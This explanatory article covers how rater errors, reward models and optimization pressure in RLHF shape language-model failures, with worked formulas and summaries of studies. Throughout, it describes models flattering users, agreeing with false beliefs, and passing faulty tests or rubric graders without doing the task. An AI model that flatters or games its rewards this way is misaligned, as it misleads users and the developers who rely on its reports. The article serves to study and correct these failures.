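# When AI behavior reveals flaws in the human judgments used to train it

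## How do human judgments shape a model?

Developers train AI language models partly on human judgments of what makes a good answer. People write sample answers, compare the model's answers, press thumbs-up buttons, write rules and design tests. Training makes the model more likely to produce whatever these people approved, so their mistakes can enter the model too. Researchers have traced some failures of language models, including flattery, cheating on tests and social bias, to errors or contradictions in these judgments.

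On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user against the facts or sound judgment. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor more agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been holding the sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers found it slightly off.

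### The routes into training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from a vast collection of mostly web pages to predict what text comes next. This does not yet make it an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that had only been pretrained produced the name George W. Bush, then continued with other politicians, calendar trivia and scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that had also gone through further training, called post-training, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped. Most judgments of what a model should produce enter during post-training. A rater is anyone whose judgment of a model's output is used in post-training, whether a paid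 annotator or an ordinary user.

The simplest way is imitation, in which people write good answers to sample questions and the model learns to produce similar text. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method many later models built on, used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models. According to Lambert, strong models now write better sample answers than most people can at that scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

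Recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one, so developers also show raters two answers to the same question and ask which is better. These choices are recorded as preference data. The rating forms differ in small ways that may matter. Some allow a tie, while an early form from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had eight grades and no midpoint, so raters had to favor one answer. Anthropic then discarded the grades and trained only on which answer won. The winning answer may still be wrong, because raters only judged it better than one other answer, which may have been wrong too.

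A user who gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is rating a single answer, with no alternative to compare it with. The user also asked the question, has read no rating guidelines, and may have a stake in getting a particular reply.

Written rules also shape a model. A specification is any explicit statement of what the developer wants, and paid raters usually work from one. In *Lecture 8* of an online course, Lambert describes the instructions for InstructGPT's raters as pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. Companies normally keep such documents private. An AI grader, a language model that judges answers, can also work from written rules. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the grader reads two answers together with a principle from a list that people wrote, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. The developer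 then uses these choices in place of human preference data. A newer form of written rules is the rubric, a checklist for one particular question. Lambert reprints one written for a request for five mysterious artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its hard rules require exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and its softer principles call for clear and engaging language. The grader checks the items one at a time, and a formula combines the results into a score.

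Developers can do without a grader when a program can check the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on code. People still decide what the program checks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even when checking is easy, developers still have to decide what to reward and by how much, since they may also care about style, consistency or length. A faulty test can also let a model pass without doing the task.

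### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Preference data cover only the answers that raters saw, while training needs a score for every new answer the model produces. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fills the gap with a second model, the reward model, which predicts how highly raters would score any answer. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the model on sample answers until it responds to questions in the right form.
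2. Collect comparisons of its answers and fit the reward model to them. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this.
3. Let the model answer further prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), score each answer with the reward model, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Repeat until the gains level off.

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

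P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

P is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B to the same question. The scores r(A) and r(B) are numbers that can be positive or negative, and exp is the exponential function. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. P is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is one point higher, and 88% when it is two points higher.

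The reward model is trained to give scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair of answers, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two, so most of the correction goes to pairs that the reward model ranks opposite to the rater. When 70 of 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting lead for A is the logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85, whatever their reasons for picking it.

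The final step has its own objective:

maximize: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_start)

Here x is a prompt and y is the model's answer. The model being trained is π, treated as a set of probabilities over all possible answers, and π_start is the same model before this stage of training began. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π_start. Developers include this penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model that drifts far enough can earn high scores with answers that nobody would like.

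Optimization pressure is how strongly training pushes the model toward high-scoring answers, and a small β means high pressure. Some papers invert the symbol. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) multiplies the penalty by 1/β, so a large β means high pressure there. A developer can also apply pressure without further training, by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, optimizes the same objective but trains the model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

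The pressure can have a large effect on the trained model's answers. In the ideal case, the objective has an exact solution, which Shapira and colleagues use in their analysis. The solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose that a question has only two possible answers, that 70% of raters prefer the flattering one, and that the starting model gives it 10% of the time. With β at 1, the trained model gives the flattering answer 21% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so 99.8% of the time, even though 30% of raters prefer the other answer. Real training only approximates this solution, because data, computing power and the model's capacity are all finite, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

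### How developers mix the sources

Raters supply only part of the training signal in current models. OpenAI says it trained the models in ChatGPT in 2025 using signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published behavior rules and popular with users, and that the relative weights of these signals shape the result. It attributes the problem with its April update to this weighting. By its account, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often informative, but in that update they combined with other changes to weaken the influence of a better signal.

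Other companies disclose the kinds of data they use but not the proportions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data alongside sample answers and data for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that post-training aims for the values in the company's written constitution, and that paid workers still choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior. According to Lambert, the shares of preference data that come from people and from AI graders are not public for the newest models.

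Cost is one reason to use AI graders instead of human raters. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from an AI grader costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert's book describes human labels as high in noise and low in bias, and AI labels as low in noise and high in bias. "Low in bias" must be relative, since the same book lists several biases that human raters pass on to models, including a preference for flattery and long answers. Some research finds that it works best to send the hard cases to people and the rest to an AI grader.

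Automatic tests and graders also complement each other. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a program can verify. The last stage of training for DeepSeek's R1, a 2025 reasoning model, used automatic checks for reasoning problems and preference-based reward models for general requests. A survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), reports a similar experiment in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

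AI graders also make mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks cases where the grader used in training marks an answer as meeting a criterion but a panel of stronger graders does not. People still influence training when an AI does the grading. They write the constitution and the instructions for making rubrics, and the grader is usually a model that has been through post-training, so a human rater's error can reach a new model through the grader.

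### Five explanations of a bad label

Suppose that a user plans to quit a job and open a bakery, shares a forecast that shows a profit in the first year, and asks for an opinion. Answer A praises the plan. Answer B points out that the forecast leaves out the payroll taxes an employer owes, and that with them the bakery loses money. A rater picks A, and the developer thinks that B was better. At least five things could lie behind the label:

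- Ignorance of a fact. The rater doesn't know that employers owe these taxes, so B looks like a quibble. Supplying the fact would change the label.
- Systematic error. The rater knows about the taxes, but the warmth of A colors the judgment, as it does for most raters. Mistakes of this kind run in the same direction, so averaging over more people does not remove them.
- Noise. The rater was tired or hit the wrong button, and might well pick B tomorrow. Such variation follows no pattern and tends to average out.
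- An unclear or contradictory instruction. The guidelines tell raters to favor supportive answers and also honest ones, with no word on which comes first. The rater followed half of them.
- A value that others do not share. The rater saw the missing taxes, read the guidelines as their author meant them, and holds that a person about to take a risk needs encouragement more than an audit. This is a value disagreement: a difference between people that remains when they share the relevant facts and understand the question in the same way.

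The categories partly overlap. A misconception that most raters hold pushes labels in one direction, as does a shared weakness for praise. Information would correct the misconception but might not reduce the weakness for praise.

Ignorance, systematic error, noise and a bad instruction are flaws because the rater, or whoever wrote the guidelines, got something wrong by their own standards. The preference for encouragement is not a flaw in this sense. A developer may still decline to train on it, perhaps for good reasons, but would then be choosing between values rather than correcting a mistake.

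All five look the same in the data, which record only the user's message, the answer that won and the answer that lost. The reward model therefore raises the score of praise whatever the reason was. Shapira and colleagues make a related point about agreement with false beliefs. A rater may favor the agreeing answer because it feels kinder or because the rater shares the user's false belief, and either reason makes agreeing answers win more often. Lambert lists as open questions whether disagreement among raters is noise or signal, and whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values.

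Collecting more labels helps with only one of the five flaws, random noise. Suppose raters are choosing between responses A and B. If a fifth of them click at random and everyone else picks B, B still wins 90 to 10. But if 70% of raters pick A because they make the same mistake, or because they share a minority value that the pool overrepresents, A wins 70 to 30 however many raters the developer asks.

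## How is a model's failure traced back to the judgments behind it?

Suppose a chatbot regularly praises bad business plans, and its training data contain many labels like the one in the bakery example. Those labels may have caused this behavior. But the chatbot may also have praised bad plans before anyone rated its answers, or it may have been trained with a reward model that did not capture the ratings accurately. The table lists the main possible causes, several of which can contribute to the same failure.

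| Possible origin | How it could lead to the praise | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Web pages about business ideas are mostly encouraging, and the model learned to write like them. | The model praises bad plans before post-training begins. |
| Raters | Raters chose praise over sound criticism. | Praise wins even when the answers are otherwise alike, and the habit weakens when only the labels change. |
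| Reward model | Raters liked praise slightly, and the reward model scores it highly everywhere. | The reward model favors praise more than people do on the same pairs. |
| Optimization | Praise has a small edge in the scores, and strong pressure turns the edge into a habit. | Praise becomes more common as pressure rises, with the reward model unchanged. |
| Reused outputs | Developers trained the model on answers from an earlier model that had the habit. | The sample answers contain the praise, and the new model has the habit without ever receiving the reward. |

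### Finding what wins votes

Because labels come without reasons, researchers look for features that winning answers share. If they choose the features in advance, they can find only what they already suspect. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the features automatically:

1. Turn each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. The result represents how the two answers differ.
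2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small neural network learns 32 features and describes each pair with about four of them, which makes the features easier to interpret.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong and have it describe the feature in words. Keep the description only if it predicts the feature's values on other pairs.
4. Estimate how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held fixed.

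The last step is a logistic regression:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × z + c × d)))

The variable z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and d is how many more words A has than B. The regression finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the raters' choices, and a positive b means having more of the feature is associated with being chosen. The length term matters because raters often favor longer answers. Without it, a dislike of short answers could look like a dislike of refusals, which tend to be short.

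Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. In the data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, refusing a request had the strongest effect, lowering an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In many of these pairs, one answer rightly refused a toxic request and the other complied. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, complying with violent or illegal requests instead lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Mixing the two datasets therefore trains a model on contradictory signals.

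The features seem to capture much of what raters cared about. In one dataset, some raters had written down their reasons, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Predictions of votes based on the features also improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a full reward model's did, on average.

A feature can predict votes without being the reason for them. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasized sustainability lost 34 points. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the users had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalize answers that emphasize sustainability,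 even when users ask about it.

Researchers can run the same kind of regression on a reward model's scores. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF, using GPT-4 to tag each text for 19 features. Other features being equal, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text before this training and 2.09 points higher after it, so training on the dataset had roughly the effect its makers intended.

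Even so, the later version of the reward model ranked 26% of the pairs opposite to the human label, and GPT-4 often agreed with it. GPT-4 agreed with the rater only 34% of the time when both versions had disagreed with the rater, compared with 86% when both had agreed. Revel and colleagues attribute many of the conflicts to ambiguous examples. GPT-4 and the reward model could also share a flaw, which their agreement alone cannot rule out.

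### Changing one feature at a time

A more direct way to learn whether a judge reacts to a feature is to change only that feature of an answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness this way. A language model rewrote an answer to add a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with the majority of three judgments deciding each pair. Four reward models scored the same kinds of pairs.

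The added features made people slightly less likely to choose an answer and made the reward model more likely to choose it. The correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. Across the five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted in more than half of the pairs.

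The researchers also looked at 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers used jargon, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time. The reward models learned a strong preference from this slight tilt, favoring jargon much more often than people did. The tilt itself may have come from something else in the jargon-heavy answers.

The reward models agreed with people fairly well on lists and chose flattering answers about as often as people did, so they did not exaggerate every human preference. Three commercial language models acting as AI graders chose flattering answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. The people in this test were not the ones who had labeled the training data, so part of the gap may be a difference between two groups of people.

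A reward model can also get its preferences from the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, built reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using the same preference data and training settings. They then scored every word in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version gave relatively higher scores to words about freedom and achievement, and the Gemma version to words about love and relationships. Because both versions were trained on the same labels, the difference cannot have come from the raters. More data narrowed the gap, but closing it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Reward models built from Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

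All of these tests require someone to choose which features to test. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose reasons why one answer outscored another. They added each proposed behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one, and accepted the explanation only if both scores moved as predicted. Explanations from GPT-4o passed 35–38% of the time, and those from a model trained on the results of such tests passed 38–48% of the time. Clumsy rewriting may account for some of the failures, but plausible explanations of a reward model's scores seem to be wrong often.

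### Auditing the reward signals

Developers often train a model on many reward signals at once, so they may have to find out which signal encouraged a habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such search. In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, the company found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. The model was putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors, and the habit grew in later models.

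The first clue was that the goblins appeared mostly in "Nerdy," a personality ChatGPT offered users, whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then examined answers that its models had produced during reinforcement learning. For the same task, it compared the scores of answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those of answers that did not. One reward, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it favored answers with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

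This did not explain why goblins also appeared outside the Nerdy setting. OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but as goblin mentions increased there during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without the instructions. The habit could then spread further if rewarded answers that happened to mention goblins were reused as sample answers in later training, making the next model more likely to mention them. OpenAI found many such answers among the sample answers for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

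The evidence fits together well, though OpenAI did not publish the most direct test, which would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026. But retiring the setting removed the instructions without changing the model's earlier training, so the drop mainly confirms where the habit was concentrated. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but its account does not report how often a model trained after those changes mentioned goblins.

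It is also unclear from the account whether people or an AI grader produced the scores. The goblins are therefore good evidence of a faulty reward, but not necessarily of a faulty rating. The problem may have been closer to an unclear instruction, because someone asked for playful language and creature metaphors were an easy way to supply it.

### Habits that predate the ratings

If a model had a habit before anyone rated its answers, the raters did not create it. They can only have strengthened it or failed to remove it. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) looked for the origin of 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They trained each of two pretrained models on each of two sets of sample questions and answers, running each combination three times with different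 random seeds.

Models that shared the same pretraining had more similar biases than models trained on the same sample answers, so pretraining explains the biases better than the sample answers do. On a clustering score where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no clear grouping, sorting the models by pretraining scored 0.104 and sorting them by sample answers scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so pretraining is far from a complete explanation. The experiment also provides little direct evidence about raters, because it swapped sample answers and not preference data.

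Two studies from late 2026 compared models' sycophancy before and after preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at every available stage of training. After learning from sample answers, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions increased most during a final stage of reinforcement learning after preference training.

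These results weaken the case that raters' judgments caused the sycophancy, but they do not rule it out. Some of the sample answers came from other companies' models, which had already been through preference training, so those answers could reflect earlier raters' tastes. Yang and colleagues also measured a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy. In all three models, it was stronger on average for the preferred answers in the preference data than for the rejected ones.

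"Sycophancy" may also cover habits with different origins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models. Before post-training, the models already shifted toward an answer that someone in the prompt endorsed, and they generally shifted more for a professor than for an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept a correct answer when the user only objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." After post-training, every version gave way to this objection more often than the model it came from, even on answers that the models had held with equal confidence. The Tülu 3 models gave way most often after training on sample answers, and less often after the preference training that followed.

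The wording of a test can also change the stage of training at which a habit seems to begin. In Yang and colleagues' test of factual questions, where the pushback included arguments and citations, pretrained models abandoned correct answers 59–78% of the time. This seems to contradict the result Yao and colleagues got when the user just objected. When they had the user name a different answer instead, the pretrained Llama 3.1 switched to it about half the time.

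### When the model's own answers skew the ratings

Raters can choose only between the answers they see, which usually come from a model, so their labels can't reveal a preference about something that never varies across those answers. *What's In My Human Feedback?* describes two datasets whose raters received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. In one, the answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question. In the other, a single model wrote four answers reflecting different values, so raters could choose between substantive positions.

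A model's answers can also make raters seem to like something they do not care about. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) demonstrated this with a model deliberately trained to respond to certain prompts with either good answers that contained the word "AI" or worse ones that did not. GPT-4.1 stood in for the raters and ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. It did not favor the word itself. When two answers were otherwise similar, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time.

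In 41.21% of the pairs GPT-4.1 labeled, the answer it preferred contained "AI" and the other did not, while the reverse was true in 0.12%. People who labeled pairs under the same instructions showed a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's choices scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of otherwise similar pairs. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing the word from about a fifth to nearly all.

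The habit appeared even without a biased reward model. Hahm and colleagues also used four outside reward models, all of which favored answers without "AI" when the rest was similar. They generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. The more answers they generated, the more often the winner contained "AI", because the good answers were the ones with the word. Here the habit came from optimizing over the model's own answers. The effect disappeared when they trained a model whose answers with and without "AI" were about equally good.

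The researchers built the link between quality and bias on purpose and leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. Weaker links seem likely, since good answers often share other features. Even a small amount may matter, because when the researchers mixed pairs with this link into ordinary preference data, the bias began to grow once those pairs made up 5% of the total.

### What counts as proof

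The experiment with the word "AI" shows why a correlation in the labels is weak evidence about raters. In a regression on those labels, the word would have strongly predicted winning, and an investigator could easily have concluded that raters liked it. Changing one feature at a time would have shown the opposite. Such a test is much better evidence of what a judge responds to, but it does not establish that the judge's reaction caused the trained model's behavior.

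To establish that human judgments caused a model's failure, researchers have to change the training and see whether the behavior changes. The less they change, the easier it is to identify the cause. Withdrawing the GPT-4o update, for instance, could not show which of its several changes had caused the flattery. A cleaner experiment keeps the starting model, prompts, answers and training settings the same and changes only the labels.

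Movva and colleagues came close to this with the votes against refusals on Chatbot Arena. They trained a reward model on the original votes and tested it on picking the safe answer out of four. It was right 8.9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was favoring unsafe answers. They then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy rose to 46.2%, while its performance on other tests stayed about the same.

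This is strong evidence that the votes caused the reward model's failure. The reversal would have worked equally well whether the voters misjudged the danger or understood it and wanted the answer anyway. The test also covered only the reward model. To show that the votes make a chatbot unsafe, researchers would have to train a chatbot with each reward model and compare the results.

Chance also affects the results, because two training runs on identical data do not produce identical models. Itzhak and colleagues found that some biases changed considerably with the random seed alone, so a convincing experiment needs several runs with each set of labels. Researchers also need access to the training data and to the model at the right stage. Outside researchers have that access for a few open models, most of them small, but only the developers can run the test on the most widely used chatbots.

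## Why do models agree with people who are wrong?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that raters reward it. People like to hear that they are right, so a model that learns from their approval learns to agree with them. Several researchers had suggested this by 2022, and Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested it in detail in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, so they could examine the reward model behind Claude 2 as well as the preference data.

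### What raters and reward models chose

The researchers first checked how common sycophancy was in five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. When a user asked for comments on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution, the assistants were more positive if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user objected to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. The assistants also went along with users' errors, often discussing a John Donne poem as Sylvia Plath's if the user credited it to her. Each assistant could name the real poet when asked directly, so ignorance does not explain these errors.

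Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters had encouraged this by analyzing 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and fit with the user's views, and a regression to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choices. Other features being equal, raters favored answers that matched the user's beliefs, and they also favored truthful answers. When two answers were otherwise equally likely to be chosen, no single feature changed those chances by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs remained among the strongest features when the researchers varied the analysis, though it was not always the strongest.

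That is a slight preference, and only a correlation. To test this more directly, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. A user stated the misconception and asked what the assistant thought. The assistant's reply was one of three kinds: a bare correction ("Actually, that doesn't seem right to me"), a correction with an explanation, or a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answers as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

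Claude 2's reward model scored the persuasive but false answer above a one-line correction 95% of the time. This is limited evidence of a flaw, because a one-line correction is a poor answer even when it is right. Corrections with explanations usually beat the false answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the reward model still preferred the false answer 45% of the time.

Human judges followed a similar pattern. For each misconception, five crowd-workers without internet access compared the explained correction with the persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. When they chose the persuasive answer, it was probably because it convinced them. They had not stated the misconception themselves, so they had little reason to feel flattered by agreement. This experiment is better evidence that raters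 lack knowledge than that they enjoy agreement.

Sharma and colleagues also studied the effects of optimizing a model against Claude 2's reward model, with mixed results. Using the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong guess or repeat a wrong attribution. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model repeated wrong attributions more often and gave more feedback slanted toward the user's preferences.

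The reward model may have done more harm by failing to remove sycophancy than by creating it. In one test, Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 of its answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model rated a sycophantic answer best for about 75% of these misconceptions, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always ranked truthful answers above sycophantic ones. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and the researchers point out that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it away.

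### How a small tilt grows

A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on a model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters choose an answer that agrees over one that corrects the user 60% of the time. For simplicity, assume all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get another. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits these choices by scoring agreeing answers higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

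Before training, the model agrees 30% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 30 to 70. Optimization pressure, k, is 1/β in the RLHF objective given earlier. In the ideal solution to that objective, training multiplies the odds by exp(0.405 × k), or 1.5 to the power k. The table also gives the results for raters with the opposite tilt.

| Pressure (k) | Model agrees, if raters choose agreement 60% of the time | Model agrees, if raters choose agreement 40% of the time |
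|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 3 | 59% | 11% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |

Above a pressure of about 3, the model agrees with the user more often than the raters chose agreement. This can also happen with a tilt smaller than 60 to 40. At 56 to 44, roughly the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature, a pressure of 5 would raise agreement from 30% to 59%.

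Real answers vary in quality, so their scores vary too. Shapira and colleagues worked out what happens without the simplifying assumption. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let r be its score. Then:

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(k × r)) / average of exp(k × r)

The covariance and the average are both over the starting model's answers to the question. The average is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive, that is, when agreeing answers tend to have larger values of exp(k × r).

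Under weak pressure, this condition simplifies. Agreement rises if the agreeing answers score higher on average than the correcting answers, that is, if the mean reward gap is positive.

Strong pressure can make agreement fall instead of rise, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 10%, which are excellent, score 3. Correcting answers then average 0.3, so agreeing answers have the higher mean reward. If agreement starts at 30%, it rises to 34% at a pressure of 0.5. At a pressure of 2 it falls to 7%, because the few excellent corrections get most of the weight.

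The covariance condition can hold even if raters don't value agreement itself. If a model's agreeing answers happen to be better written, agreement will become more common as scores rise, just as the word "AI" did in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues.

### From votes to the reward gap

To connect the reward gap to the raters, Shapira and colleagues consider only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. Other pairs say nothing directly about how raters weigh agreement against correction. For each mixed pair, let P be the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds:

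B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

If the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the mean reward gap is positive exactly when B is positive. Real choices fit the formula only roughly, so the researchers can guarantee a positive gap only if B is large compared with the reward model's errors on these pairs.

B can be negative even if raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose 60% of raters choose agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, perhaps because the agreeing answer there is dangerous. Agreement wins nine of the ten pairs and 54% of all votes, yet B is about −0.09. Under weak pressure, training on these votes would make the model agree slightly less. So knowing how often raters prefer agreement is not enough to predict the effect of training.

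The researchers tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which a user suggests an answer or objects to the one already given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, and three publicly available reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had well over ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

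So the reward models favored correction on most prompts, which fits what Sharma and colleagues found. The 30–40% figure is rough. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions and may have differed in tone or length, and the researchers did not control for these differences. Not every prompt contained a false belief. In one, the user guesses that the answer to "What is your favorite color?" is blue. Companies often use much larger reward models than these.

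Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gap predicts a model's behavior. They had a different model answer the same prompts several times and used the reward model to pick the best answer. As the number of samples grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the gap favored agreement, and less often on the others. Some match was likely because the same reward model was used to measure the gap and to choose the answers. But the test does show that a gap measured on one model's answers can predict whether selecting among another model's answers increases agreement.

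The effect of preference training also depends on the starting model. In the worked example, a model that agreed only 1% of the time before training would agree just 7% of the time at a pressure of 5. Preference training can do much more damage to a model that already agrees fairly often, and many models seem to do so before it begins. In the three open models that Yang and colleagues studied, most of the sycophancy was in place before preference training. This may be partly because the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many sample answers as preference examples.

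Yang and colleagues also ranked the training datasets by how strongly they activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy. For each model, the top four datasets were all sets of sample answers. Many of the highest-ranked sets involved personas and contained words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the ranking may partly reflect cheerfulness rather than agreement with false beliefs.

### A penalty for agreement

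Shapira and colleagues propose a way to stop the amplification without discarding the rest of the reward. When a prompt contains a false belief, the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every answer that agrees with it:

corrected score = r − λ × A

The right size for λ depends on how much the reward favors agreement at the chosen pressure:

λ = (1/k) × ln(M₁ / M₀), or zero if this is negative

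M₁ is the average of exp(k × r) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the worked example, λ is 0.405 at any pressure, which exactly cancels the raters' tilt and keeps agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the result of ordinary RLHF, as measured by KL divergence.

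The penalty only prevents an increase, so the original 30% remains. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult because an answer can endorse a belief implicitly, for example by leaving out the evidence against it. Under strong training pressure, a model may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, or the penalty will discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

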